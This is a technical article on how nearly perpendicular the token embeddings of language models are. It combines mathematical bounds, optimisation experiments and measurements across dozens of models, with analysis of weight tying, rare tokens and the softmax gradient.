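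At least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs must lie outside the range of 89 to 91 degrees, although Sanderson and Sun describe these outliers as "a few pairs". The Welch argument sets a minimum for the sum of the squared cosines, and pairs within that range contribute very little to it. The outliers were easy to miss in a histogram because they make up only about 1 per cent of all pairs. Checking the largest absolute cosine would have revealed the problem.

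The correction also includes estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder. He estimates that at 85 degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10¹⁷. This estimate is safe, because choosing vectors one at a time guarantees at least 9 × 10¹⁹. Yoder also suggests that the range from 89 to 91 degrees isn't interesting below 250,000 dimensions. That is reasonable for random vectors, since the union bound first guarantees more vectors than dimensions at about 157,000 dimensions. It is wrong for the best arrangement, since the 8.4 million Kerdock directions in 4,096 dimensions are all between 89.1 and 90.9 degrees apart.

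### Alon's bound for larger tolerances

Above a tolerance of 1/√d, the upper limit has to come from a different argument. One could compare areas. Nearly perpendicular directions have caps around them that do not overlap, so the sphere's area limits how many can fit. Luisto uses this method to calculate a limit of about 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ directions for 768 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1. For exactly perpendicular directions, the same method gives a limit of about 7 × 10¹¹⁶, but the true maximum is 768. The method gives such loose limits because caps pack very inefficiently in high dimensions, so their total area hardly restricts how many fit.

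Alon gives a much stronger bound by looking at rank, the number of independent rows in a matrix. An identity matrix has ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere and full rank. Alon proves that a matrix close to it must still have a high rank. If an m-by-m matrix has ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than ε, with ε between 1/√m and 1/2, its rank is at least

c · ln m / (ε² ln(1/ε))

where c is a positive constant. The table of inner products of m vectors has rank at most d, so m can be at most exp(dε² ln(1/ε)/c). Compared with the random guarantee, the exponent has an extra factor of ln(1/ε) and a different constant. For a fixed tolerance, the best possible number of directions therefore does grow exponentially with the dimension, but no faster than that.

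The proof raises every entry of the matrix to a power p. The ones stay the same, while an entry of 0.1 shrinks to 10⁻ᵖ. The rank may grow, but at most to the number of ways to choose p items from d + p − 1. A large enough p makes the other entries so small that the eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound works again, with the new rank in place of d. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, the best choice, p = 19, gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ directions.

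Alon also uses the theorem to show that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is close to optimal. Even if all the points are equally far apart, the number of dimensions needed grows at least as fast as ln m / (δ² ln(1/δ)). The lemma is therefore weak in 768 dimensions more because of its constants and the conversion to cosines than because of its general form. The theorem does not require the matrix to be symmetric, so Garg and colleagues can apply it to the inner products between probe vectors and representation vectors to bound how many features can be read back.

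### What optimisation finds

Between the guarantees and the upper limits, the only guide for most dimensions is to search for good arrangements by computer. Luisto tried three methods:

- drawing twice as many random vectors as needed and discarding the worst half
- projecting a random set of perpendicular vectors from a higher dimension, again with twice as many as needed
- treating each vector and its opposite as points that repel one another, and moving them step by step to lower the total energy

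The energy of each pair of points was one divided by a power of their distance. Higher powers give more weight to the closest pairs, and Luisto found that convergence improved up to a power of about 16. Beyond that, results got worse, probably because of rounding errors. Loss functions that directly targeted the largest cosines did not work well. In 768 dimensions, Luisto's best coherence was 0.032 for 1,000 vectors, 0.047 for 2,000 and 0.082 for 8,000.

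Guha ran a similar search with a steeper penalty, which raises each absolute cosine to a power between 40 and 60 and adds the results, so the largest cosines dominate the sum. The search used 5,000 steps of a standard optimiser in spaces of 13 different sizes, between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The smaller spaces held 2,000 to 8,000 vectors, and those with 1,536 dimensions or more held up to 32,000.

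Guha also generated random sets for comparison and kept the best of 1,000 draws at each size. The coherence of these best sets closely followed √(C ln m / d), with C at about 3.03. The leading term for a typical draw has C = 4, but the smaller terms and the selection of the best draw both lower the constant. The formulas for the random baseline predict roughly 3 for sets of this size.

The optimised sets did not follow this formula. With the best value of C, its average error was about 975 per cent. Replacing ln m with ln(m/d) reduced the error to 7.9 per cent, again with only one constant to fit:

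coherence ≈ √(1.293 · ln(m/d) / d)

The change makes sense when m equals d, because the vectors can then be exactly perpendicular, and ln(m/d) is zero but ln m is not. For m slightly above d, the new formula gives about 1.14 times the Welch bound. Percentage errors probably exaggerate the improvement, though, because the best coherence is close to zero when m is close to d, so even a small absolute error there is a large percentage error.

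The results for 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions can be set side by side:

| Arrangement of 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions | Largest absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Random, median draw | 0.200 |
| Random, best of 1,000 draws (Guha's fit) | 0.188 |
| Best search result of Luisto | 0.082 |
| Optimised vectors, Guha's fitted formula | 0.063 |
| Welch bound | 0.034 |

Optimisation cuts the worst overlap to less than half of what random choice gives. Luisto suggested that similar results from different methods would be weak evidence that a mathematical limit was near. Guha's formula gives 0.063, which differs from 0.082 by well more than the formula's typical error, and this indicates that 0.082 is not close to the limit. The gap is wider for 8,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, where Luisto reached 0.053 and the formula gives 0.029.

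Guha's formula doesn't give the lowest possible coherence either. For 8.4 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it gives 0.049, about three times the coherence of the Kerdock directions. The formula describes what gradient descent can reach when its only task is to separate vectors. Guha treats this as a stand-in for training, but a language model learns to predict tokens, and Luisto points out that its purpose is not to minimise cosines.

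Estimating capacity with the formula requires even more caution, because m depends exponentially on ε². Guha also fitted a version with four constants, which lowers the average error only slightly, from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent. But in 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.0645, the one-constant formula gives about 2.2 billion directions and the four-constant formula gives about 40 million. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, even though the formulas fit the tested sets almost equally well, because both extrapolate far beyond those sets, which had at most 32,000 vectors. Guha's capacity figures for named models come from the four-constant version and extrapolate just as far.

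## Measuring the embeddings of a trained model

To calculate capacity figures for named models, Guha computes the cosines between all pairs of each model's token embeddings and sets the tolerance ε to their mean plus two standard deviations. The capacity figures are therefore only as reliable as this measurement, which depends on which matrix we use, which rows we keep and which summary statistic we report.

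### Choosing the matrix

The input and output matrices of an untied model can have quite different geometry. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared a tied and an untied version of the open model OLMo-1B. They rotated one matrix to line up with another as closely as possible, then computed the cosine between each token's two vectors and averaged over tokens. Rotation leaves every cosine within a matrix unchanged, so two matrices that matched perfectly after rotation would have identical cosine statistics.

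The untied model's input and output matrices averaged only 0.44. The tied matrix reached 0.67 with the untied output matrix but 0.42 with the untied input matrix. The two OLMo versions also differed in their training data, so tying is not the only possible cause, but GPT-Neo (tied) showed the same order when compared with Pythia (untied), with 0.51 for the output matrix and 0.38 for the input matrix. Measurements on a tied matrix therefore mostly describe output vectors, and comparing them with measurements on an untied model's input matrix partly compares two kinds of vector.

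### Dropping rows that training never reached

Embedding matrices contain rows that are rarely or never used in training. Some are padding, added to round V up to a convenient number, such as from 50,257 to 50,304. Others belong to tokens that the tokenizer never produces. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these by converting a token's identifier to text, tokenizing that text and checking whether the same identifier comes back. Still others belong to tokens that can occur in text but rarely did in training, such as the fragments of usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary.

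In an untied model, the input row of a token absent from the training data receives no training signal. Weight decay, a common training rule that reduces weights slightly at every step, shrinks the row towards zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found 251 such rows in the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, and 250 of them had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Apart from rounding, this shrinking changes a row's length but not its direction, so scaling the row back to length one recovers its random initial direction. Including such rows in the measurement therefore makes the model's embeddings look closer to the random baseline than the trained ones are.

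In a tied model, by contrast, training lowers the scores of all absent tokens at every step. This pushes their vectors in a similar direction, so the cosines between them are large.

Both problems are common but affect few rows. Liu and colleagues audited 291 model repositories and found rows with a norm below one millionth, for tokens that text can produce, in 67 of 190 untied models and none of 101 tied ones. Land and Bartolo confirmed that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary. If 1 per cent of rows are affected, they appear in about 2 per cent of pairs, which barely moves the mean but can change the maximum and the nearest-neighbour lists.

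In untied models, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of their embedding rows, shortest first. In tied models, they rank tokens by their cosine with the average of some known unused rows. Neither ranking has a natural cutoff, so they take the top 2 per cent and prompt the model to repeat each token. On one OLMo model, this found 175 of the 191 tokens that the same test found in the whole vocabulary.

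### Scaling the rows and choosing pairs

Next we scale each remaining row to length one. Without this step, differences in scale can be mistaken for differences in direction, because the average vector gets longer when the rows do. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes building token vectors from the tokens' spelling, reports that the average embedding has length 22 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 0.35 in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and describes GPT-OSS as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. But the mean cosine, which ignores length, was 0.05 for GPT-OSS and 0.13 for Llama, so by that measure the Llama embeddings share a direction more strongly.

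The first measurement should leave the embeddings uncentred, since centring removes the shared direction we want to detect. A second pass with centred vectors helps when inspecting neighbours, because a strong shared direction raises all the cosines.

A vocabulary of 130,000 tokens has about 8.4 billion pairs. Computing every pair's cosine is feasible in blocks, but sampling tokens and comparing each with the whole vocabulary takes less compute. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating text by gradually removing noise from embeddings, samples 4,096 tokens per model. For a vocabulary of 130,000, that takes roughly half a billion cosines and gives the exact nearest neighbour of each sampled token.

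A small random sample of pairs would miss nearly all the close neighbours. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) samples 1,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer. In the embeddings of Moonshot's Moonlight-16B-A3B, the average token has 12 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, but 1,000 random pairs would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including even one pair that close.

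### What each statistic reveals and hides

The mean cosine between pairs of embeddings is about zero for random vectors, and a clearly positive mean indicates that the embeddings share a direction. Over a large vocabulary, the mean is almost exactly the squared length of the average unit vector. A mean of 0.27 corresponds to an average vector of length 0.52, and the embeddings have an average cosine of 0.52 with that vector. Because a squared length can't be negative, the mean for a vocabulary of V tokens can't fall more than 1/(V − 1) below zero. Any visible shift in the mean must therefore be to the right, so the direction of the shift isn't evidence for Guha's suggestion that cosine distributions sit slightly to the right of zero because models avoid negative similarities.

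Embeddings can have a mean cosine of zero and still be unevenly spread. For example, they could be confined to 100 of 768 dimensions, or form two tight clumps of equal size on opposite sides of the origin.

The standard deviation, whose random value is 1/√d, would expose both cases. Together with the mean it gives the effective dimension:

effective dimension = 1 / (mean² + standard deviation²)

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* cites an objection by Rudman and colleagues that the mean cosine does not measure how evenly the variance of a set of vectors is spread across dimensions. Their alternative, IsoScore, is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and ranges from 0 to 1. Adding the same vector to every embedding does not change IsoScore, so it cannot detect a shared direction. The effective dimension is sensitive to both uneven variance and a shared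 direction but does not distinguish between them, which is a reason to report the mean and standard deviation as well.

The share of pairs whose cosine similarity is within a fixed tolerance of zero is easy to understand but hard to compare across models. With a tolerance of 0.1, it includes 99.45 per cent of random pairs in 768 dimensions and all but about one in seven billion in 4,096. A share of 99.9 per cent is therefore better than random in the smaller space but far worse than random in the larger one.

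The nearest-neighbour cosine is the largest cosine between one token and any other. It detects crowding that the other statistics miss because they average over it. Jia and colleagues calculate that the largest of about 130,000 independent standard normal draws is 4.44 on average. Multiplying by 1/√d gives an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.07 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. It doesn't show how many close neighbours a token has, so it needs to be reported with a count of them. It also misses large negative cosines, although Luisto found no cosines near −1.

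### Older models

Luisto's thirteen models are variants of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with 512 to 1,024 dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarities between embeddings have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054, which is one and a half times the value for random vectors. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The effective dimension is about 13 for GPT-2 and 3.5 for DistilBERT. Luisto found that the distributions look close to normal once shifted and rescaled. If GPT-2's distribution is treated as normal, fewer than one pair in a thousand has a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero.

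RoBERTa-base's token embeddings are much closer to orthogonal. Their pairwise cosine similarities have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.054, and their effective dimension is about 290. About 91 per cent of pairs should have a cosine similarity between -0.1 and 0.1.

More dimensions did not bring these models closer to the baseline. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 dimensions and a mean of 0.32. T5-large also has 1,024 dimensions, and its mean is about twice that of T5-base. Two versions of BERT-base have the same number of dimensions, but the mean is 0.14 for the version that distinguishes capital letters and 0.44 for the one that does not.

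### Two groups among 45 open models

Guha reports the mean plus two standard deviations for 45 more recent models with 640 to 16,384 dimensions. This value is below 0.1 for 31 models and above 0.2 for the other 14. For comparison, the table below includes the value for random vectors in d dimensions, 2/√d.

| Model | d | Tied? | Mean + 2 s.d. | Random value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | no | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
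| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | no | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | no | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | no | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | yes | 0.074 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | no | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | yes | 0.202 | 0.059 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 1,024 | yes | 0.252 | 0.063 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | no | 0.230 | 0.037 | 6.2 |
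| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | yes | 0.282 | 0.044 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | yes | 0.999 | 0.036 | 28 |

Guha observes that within the low group, larger models tend to have lower values, and reads this as a preference for stricter near-orthogonality. Much of that decline would occur with random vectors, because 2/√d also falls. Llama 3.1's ratio to the baseline rises with model size, from 1.8 at 8 billion parameters to 2.0 at 70 billion and 3.1 at 405 billion, so the larger models are further from random. The groups also overlap on this ratio, since Llama 2 70B is in the low group but has a higher ratio than Gemma 3 1B or Qwen 3 0.6B.

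Some models do fall between 0.1 and 0.2, so that gap is not a general rule either. Luisto's figures give 0.13 for RoBERTa-base, 0.16 for T5-base and 0.18 for T5-small. Jia and colleagues' figures give 0.11 for LLaDA-8B, a newer model. Guha's sample also contains many closely related models, which makes clusters more likely. For example, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.2 have identical values to five decimal places.

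Adding the mean to the standard deviation also hides whether a high value comes from a high mean or a wide spread. Guha describes the high group as typically having means of 0.1 to 0.9, yet *Kronecker Embeddings* gives means of only 0.05 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.06 for Gemma 3 1B. Subtracting these from Guha's values leaves standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.07, which are 4.8 and 2.4 times those of random vectors. These two models are in the high group mainly because their cosines are widely spread. Llama 3.2 1B has both a high mean, at 0.13, and a wide spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

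Gemma 7B's value of 0.999 is an extreme outlier, since the other Gemma models range from 0.07 to 0.42, and Guha did not investigate it. A reader would want to see the mean, standard deviation and histogram separately before relying on the 0.999 figure.

### How far tying explains the split

Guha notes that nearly all the models in the high group are tied. The flags in the audit by Liu and colleagues and in the survey by Land and Bartolo, together with the practice of each model's family where neither covers it, allow a rough count:

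| | Below 0.1 | Above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 3 | 12 |
| Untied | 28 | 2 |

Tying alone predicts the correct group for 40 of the 45 models. The exceptions are three tied models in the low group (Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B) and two untied models in the high group (GPT-OSS 20B and 120B). *Kronecker Embeddings* lists GPT-OSS 120B as tied, which would remove one exception, but the audit lists both GPT-OSS models as untied, based on their configuration files.

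Tied models are usually small, so the split could be due to size. The Qwen 3 models don't settle this. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models as tied and the 8B, 14B and 32B models as untied. Guha's values drop from 0.21 at 4B to 0.06 at 8B, where tying stops, but the dimension also rises there from 2,560 to 4,096.

Comparing models with the same dimension is more informative. TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 1B both have 2,048 dimensions and about a billion parameters, but the untied TinyLlama has a value of 0.06 and the tied Llama has 0.28. Among models with 3,072 dimensions, the untied Phi 3 mini has 0.06 and the tied Llama 3.2 3B has 0.29. The models also differ in vocabulary and training, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a small dimension is not enough to put a model in the high group.

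Dimension seems to matter among the tied models. All twelve with 3,584 dimensions or fewer are in the high group, and all three with 3,840 or more are in the low group. But those three are all Gemma models, so something else about Google's training could be responsible. RoBERTa-base is another reason to doubt that dimension is the explanation, because it is tied and has only 768 dimensions, yet its mean is close to zero.

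### Close neighbours in eight models

Jia and colleagues give the most detailed measurements. They dropped special tokens, rows without a tokenizer entry and rows whose length was at most one trillionth, and did not centre the rest. This length cutoff would keep rows like the shrunken ones in OLMoE, so a cutoff relative to the typical length would be safer. Four of the eight models (the two LLaDA models, Dream and Nemotron) generate text by diffusion, refining a whole block of tokens over several steps, and the others generate one token at a time.

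The random values in brackets and the effective dimensions in this table follow from the formulas above.

| Model | d | Mean | Standard deviation | Pairs within 0.1 | Average nearest-neighbour cosine | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 0.030 | 0.042 (0.016) | 94.8% | 0.43 (0.07) | 380 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 2,048 | 0.020 | 0.034 (0.022) | 98.3% | 0.47 (0.10) | 660 |
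| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.017 | 0.021 (0.016) | 99.9% | 0.23 (0.07) | 1,340 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.017 | 0.021 (0.016) | 99.9% | 0.23 (0.07) | 1,330 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.020 (0.016) | 99.9% | 0.34 (0.07) | 1,550 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 3,584 | 0.017 | 0.034 (0.017) | 98.9% | 0.32 (0.07) | 700 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 2,048 | 0.023 | 0.030 (0.022) | 98.8% | 0.49 (0.10) | 690 |
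| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 4,096 | 0.027 | 0.026 (0.016) | 99.1% | 0.35 (0.07) | 710 |

Two of these models also appear in Guha's list, and the results agree to within 0.0002 for both. Guha used all token embeddings, so the ones dropped here evidently made little difference to the mean and spread. The eight results are not all independent, because the DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B and has almost the same embeddings.

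Every mean is at most 0.03, so none of these models has a shared direction nearly as strong as GPT-2's. But nearest neighbours are, on average, about three to six times as close as in a random vocabulary. In each model, the median token's cosine with its nearest neighbour is at least twice the largest cosine we would expect among all pairs of random vectors. At least 1 per cent of the sampled tokens in every model have a neighbour with a cosine of about 0.5 or more.

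Close neighbours are too few to affect the histogram much. The average Qwen3-8B token has 0.4 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, and the average Moonlight token has 12, out of well over 100,000 candidates. Many of these neighbours are the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that the five nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3 were all variants of "run" itself, with no "runs" or "running" among them.

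### How the three versions of the assumption fare

The strictest version of quasi-orthogonality, that every pair of embeddings is nearly perpendicular, fails in all eight models at any tolerance below about 0.5. Training caused this, since a vocabulary of random embeddings in 4,096 dimensions would usually pass at a tolerance of about 0.1.

A typical pair of embeddings has a small cosine in many large untied models, so the second version holds for those models at a tolerance of 0.1. That tolerance is lenient in 4,096 dimensions. About ten million pairs of Qwen3-8B tokens exceed it, compared with one or two pairs in a random vocabulary of the same size. At a tolerance of 0.031, which is two standard deviations of the cosine between random vectors, 95 per cent of random pairs would pass. If the trained cosines are roughly normal, only about three quarters of pairs would pass in Qwen3-8B and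 Llama-3.1-8B, and fewer than half in LLaDA-8B.

The third version uses the average squared cosine, which in the eight models is between 2.6 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 11 (LLaDA-8B) times the random value. These averages are still small in absolute terms, and random vectors in 380 to 1,550 dimensions would have the same ones. A calculation of typical interference that assumed 4,096 dimensions would therefore be too optimistic, but not wildly so.

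Many small tied models fail all three. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports a mean cosine of 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, which alone limits its effective dimension to about 5 out of 576. Llama 3.2 1B has an effective dimension of roughly 44 out of 2,048, and only about a third of its pairs are likely to have cosines within 0.1 of zero. GPT-OSS 120B, a large untied model, also does badly. Its effective dimension is about 94 out of 2,880, lower than that of the much smaller and older RoBERTa-base, so knowing a model's size and whether its embeddings are tied is no substitute for measuring them.

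## Diagnosing why embeddings depart from the baseline

A low effective dimension like that of GPT-OSS 120B shows that embeddings crowd together, but not how. Trained embeddings commonly depart from the random baseline in four ways:

- Nearly all the vectors lean in one shared direction.
- A few directions carry much of the vectors' squared length, with some tokens on the positive side and others on the negative side.
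- Related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" form small, tight clusters.
- Rare or untrained tokens lie together in one clump.

### The second-moment matrix

Scale the embeddings to length one and call them u₁ to u_V. Their second-moment matrix is

M = (u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u_Vu_Vᵀ) / V

This is a d-by-d table of average products of coordinates. As before, its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d are shares of squared length that add up to 1. The sum of their squares is the trace of M², the sum of its diagonal entries. Multiplying out M² gives one term for every ordered pair of tokens, and the trace of (uᵢuᵢᵀ)(uⱼuⱼᵀ) is (uᵢ·uⱼ)². Therefore

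λ₁² + … + λ_d² = average of (uᵢ·uⱼ)² over all pairs

The average includes each vector paired with itself, which adds only about 1/V. The inverse of this average is the effective dimension, which equals n when n eigenvalues are 1/n and the rest are zero.

The mean cosine equals the squared length of the average vector ū, because multiplying out ū·ū gives the average of uᵢ·uⱼ over all pairs. The average squared coordinate along ū is at least the square of the average coordinate, so the largest eigenvalue of M is at least the mean cosine. If the mean cosine is 0.27, a single direction therefore carries at least 27 per cent of the squared length, compared with 0.13 per cent if the squared length were spread evenly over 768 dimensions.

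### GPT-2 before and after centring

For the smallest GPT-2, Luisto measured a mean cosine of 0.2697 and a standard deviation of 0.0537, which give an average squared cosine of 0.0727 + 0.0029 = 0.0756. The shared direction accounts for 96 per cent of this total, which is why the effective dimension is only about 13.

Centring subtracts ū from every vector. If aᵢ is token i's average cosine with the whole vocabulary, the inner product of two centred vectors is

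uᵢ·uⱼ − aᵢ − aⱼ + 0.2697

The average square of this quantity is the variance of the cosines minus twice the variance of aᵢ, so it is at most 0.0029. The average squared length falls from 1 to 0.7303. For vectors that no longer have length one, the effective dimension is the square of the average squared length divided by the average squared inner product. The effective dimension is therefore at least 0.7303² / 0.0029, or roughly 185.

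Both 13 and 185 are estimates from two summary figures. The 185 is a lower bound, because any variation in aᵢ would raise it. Centring the raw rows, as most software does, would also change the 185 slightly, because the lengths of GPT-2's rows vary by about 11 per cent.

The same algebra shows that almost all tokens share the direction. An average square cannot be negative, so the variance of aᵢ is at most half the variance of the cosines. The averages aᵢ therefore have a standard deviation of at most 0.038 around their mean of 0.27. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 2 per cent of tokens can have an average cosine of zero or below, so a clump of rare tokens can't explain GPT-2's high mean.

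Repeating the calculation for other models separates those with one problem from those with two:

| Model | d | Effective dimension | Share due to the mean | Floor after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 768 | 3.5 | 96% | 21 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 768 | 13 | 96% | 185 |
| T5-large | 1,024 | 64 | 86% | 350 |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 290 | 16% | 320 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 94 | 24% | 110 |
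| LLaDA-8B | 4,096 | 380 | 34% | 530 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,550 | 39% | 2,400 |

In GPT-2 and T5-large, the vectors are fairly well spread apart from the shared direction. DistilBERT has an equally dominant shared direction, but its guaranteed figure after centring is only 21, so its vectors may also be crowded in a second way. In GPT-OSS 120B, the shared direction accounts for only a small part of the departure from the baseline.

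### Telling the departures apart

Summary figures can identify a shared direction, but distinguishing the other departures requires the eigenvalues, the nearest neighbours and the tokens themselves.

| Departure | Mean cosine | Eigenvalues after centring | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Clearly positive | Can be nearly equal | Almost all |
| Dominant directions | Can be zero | A few far above the rest | Many, on both sides |
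| Small clusters | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | A handful per cluster |
| Clump of rare tokens | Raised if the clump is large | One high if the clump is large | Rare tokens, on one side |

A finite set of random vectors also has slightly unequal eigenvalues. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, these eigenvalues lie between about (1 − √(d/V))²/d and (1 + √(d/V))²/d. For a matrix of GPT-2's shape, the range is 0.77/768 to 1.26/768. Eigenvalues well above this range indicate real structure.

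A dominant direction can greatly reduce the effective dimension without changing the mean cosine. Suppose one direction carries 10 per cent of every vector's squared length in 4,096 dimensions, half the tokens have positive coordinates along it and half negative, and the rest of each vector is random. The mean cosine is zero, but the effective dimension is only 98. The histogram of cosines has two humps, near 0.1 and −0.1. One can find out what such a direction represents by listing the tokens with the largest positive and negative coordinates along its eigenvector.

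Small clusters barely affect the eigenvalues because they contain so few pairs. The average Moonlight token has 12 neighbours with cosines above 0.3. Even if all 12 were exact copies of it, they would supply less than a tenth of the model's average squared cosine, so small clusters cannot explain why its effective dimension is 690 instead of 2,048. These clusters are easy to find by looking at nearest neighbours. Guha finds each token's nearest neighbour, then counts how often each token is the nearest neighbour of another. The tokens with the highest counts are at the centre of clusters of spelling and capitalization variants, typically with more than ten members. Guha suggests that tokens related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", don't cluster this way but each lean towards a shared direction such as "animal", which would give them a smaller cosine with each other. Guha calls this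 distinction speculative.

A cluster of untrained tokens can be just as hard to detect from averages. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, examined the input matrices of 13 models. GLM-4.7, an untied model with 151,552 rows, has 485 with almost no length. Of these, 128 are exactly zero and have no direction, while the other 357 share a single direction. Those 357 rows would add only about 3 per cent to the average squared cosine of random vectors in the model's 5,120 dimensions, but they raise the coherence to 1. Rows shrunk by weight decay therefore do not always keep independent random directions.

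Sorting tokens by frequency is a better way to look for such a clump than sorting them by row length. Quemy counted tokens in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared the counts with row lengths. In five of the six Pythia models, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.51, so rarer tokens tended to have shorter rows. But in GPT-2 it was −0.46, and the shortest rows belonged to frequent tokens. These correlations are less informative for newer models, because WikiText-103 contains only a quarter to a half of their vocabularies.

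### Rare tokens and the softmax gradient

The oldest of the proposed causes concerns the output layer. A model turns its token scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, write out how this moves the output vectors. At a position with final hidden state h, the vector of token v changes in proportion to

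(1 − p_v)·h if v is the next token, and −p_v·h if it is not

where p_v is the probability the model gave to v. Each output vector moves towards the hidden states that its token follows and away from all the others. A rare token is almost never the next one, so it receives almost nothing but the push away. If the hidden states have an average direction, rare tokens all move in the opposite one.

In 2019 Gao and colleagues named the resulting crowding the representation degeneration problem. A follow-up, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), tested the cause by freezing only the rare tokens' embeddings during training, which reduced crowding across the whole vocabulary. The paper attributes the crowding mainly to the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens away from the hidden states of more frequent ones, and proposes that crowding among the rare tokens then causes the other tokens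 to crowd.

By a rough calculation, most of the vocabulary counts as "rare". Early in training, a model gives every token a probability near 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. If hidden states are still similar to one another, the embedding of a token with frequency f moves along the average hidden state in proportion to f − 1/V, so every token rarer than average moves in the opposite direction. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which makes the frequency of the k-th most common word proportional to 1/k^α, with α near 1. If α is 1.1, about 94 per cent of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are rarer than average.

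This largely matches GPT-2's shared direction. However, the calculation predicts that the most frequent 6 per cent of tokens are pushed the opposite way, while at most 2 per cent have an average cosine of zero or below. Most of those frequent tokens must have turned towards the shared direction later, as the 2021 paper's proposal would require. RoBERTa-base is harder to explain. Its embeddings are also tied and learned through a softmax, but their mean cosine is close to zero, unlike that of RoBERTa-large. The softmax gradient can produce a shared direction, but its strength evidently depends on other details of training.

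### What tying and frequency explain

The softmax gradient reaches the input embeddings only if the model ties them to the output vectors. Lopardo and colleagues found that output gradients dominate the shared matrix early in training, when the push on rare tokens should also be strongest. This fits the high means in tied models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the low means (0.03 or less) in the untied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

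Tying explains much less about the other departures. *Kronecker Embeddings* found clusters of spelling variants in both tied and untied models. The cosines of GPT-OSS 120B are widely spread even though the model is untied, which means output gradients did not act directly on its input matrix. Quemy also suggests that tying prevents very short rows, because it updates every row at every step. The three tied models in that survey have no row below half the median length, while the ten untied ones have hundreds or thousands. But one of the three, Gemma-4, has rows of equal length by construction, so only the other two test the idea.

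Short rows generally move far from their random starting directions, even though an untied model learns a token's input row only from the token's occurrences and so has little data for rare tokens. Quemy compared two Pythia models with their initial checkpoints and found that the shortest tenth of the rows had moved as far as the others, with a cosine of about 0.02 between a row's starting and final directions. The rows of tokens that never occur do often stay close to their starting directions.

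Guha proposes that most pairs of embeddings stay nearly perpendicular because they start that way at random initialization and training largely preserves this. In these Pythia models, however, training replaced almost all of each row's original direction. If their embeddings are still nearly perpendicular, training must have arranged the new directions that way or scattered them widely enough to have the same effect.

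### Shared next-token statistics

Yao and Xu offer an explanation for clusters of related tokens. They consider the direct route through the model, where a token's embedding passes along the residual stream to the output. On this route, training moves the embedding of token s towards the average output vector of the tokens that follow s, weighted by how often each one follows it. The embeddings of tokens with similar followers therefore move in similar directions. A token's output vector likewise moves towards the average embedding of the tokens that come before it. In a tied model, both effects act on the same row of the shared embedding matrix.

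They first tested this kind of effect on artificial addition problems. The input was a number from 101 to 140 or thereabouts and two smaller numbers from 11 to 20, each with its own learned vector, and the output was their sum. Three versions of the task isolated different statistics:

- When each small number came with its own distribution of answers, the vectors for 11 to 20 quickly arranged themselves in numerical order.
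- When the answers had the same distribution for every small number but the accompanying inputs differed, the same order appeared more slowly.
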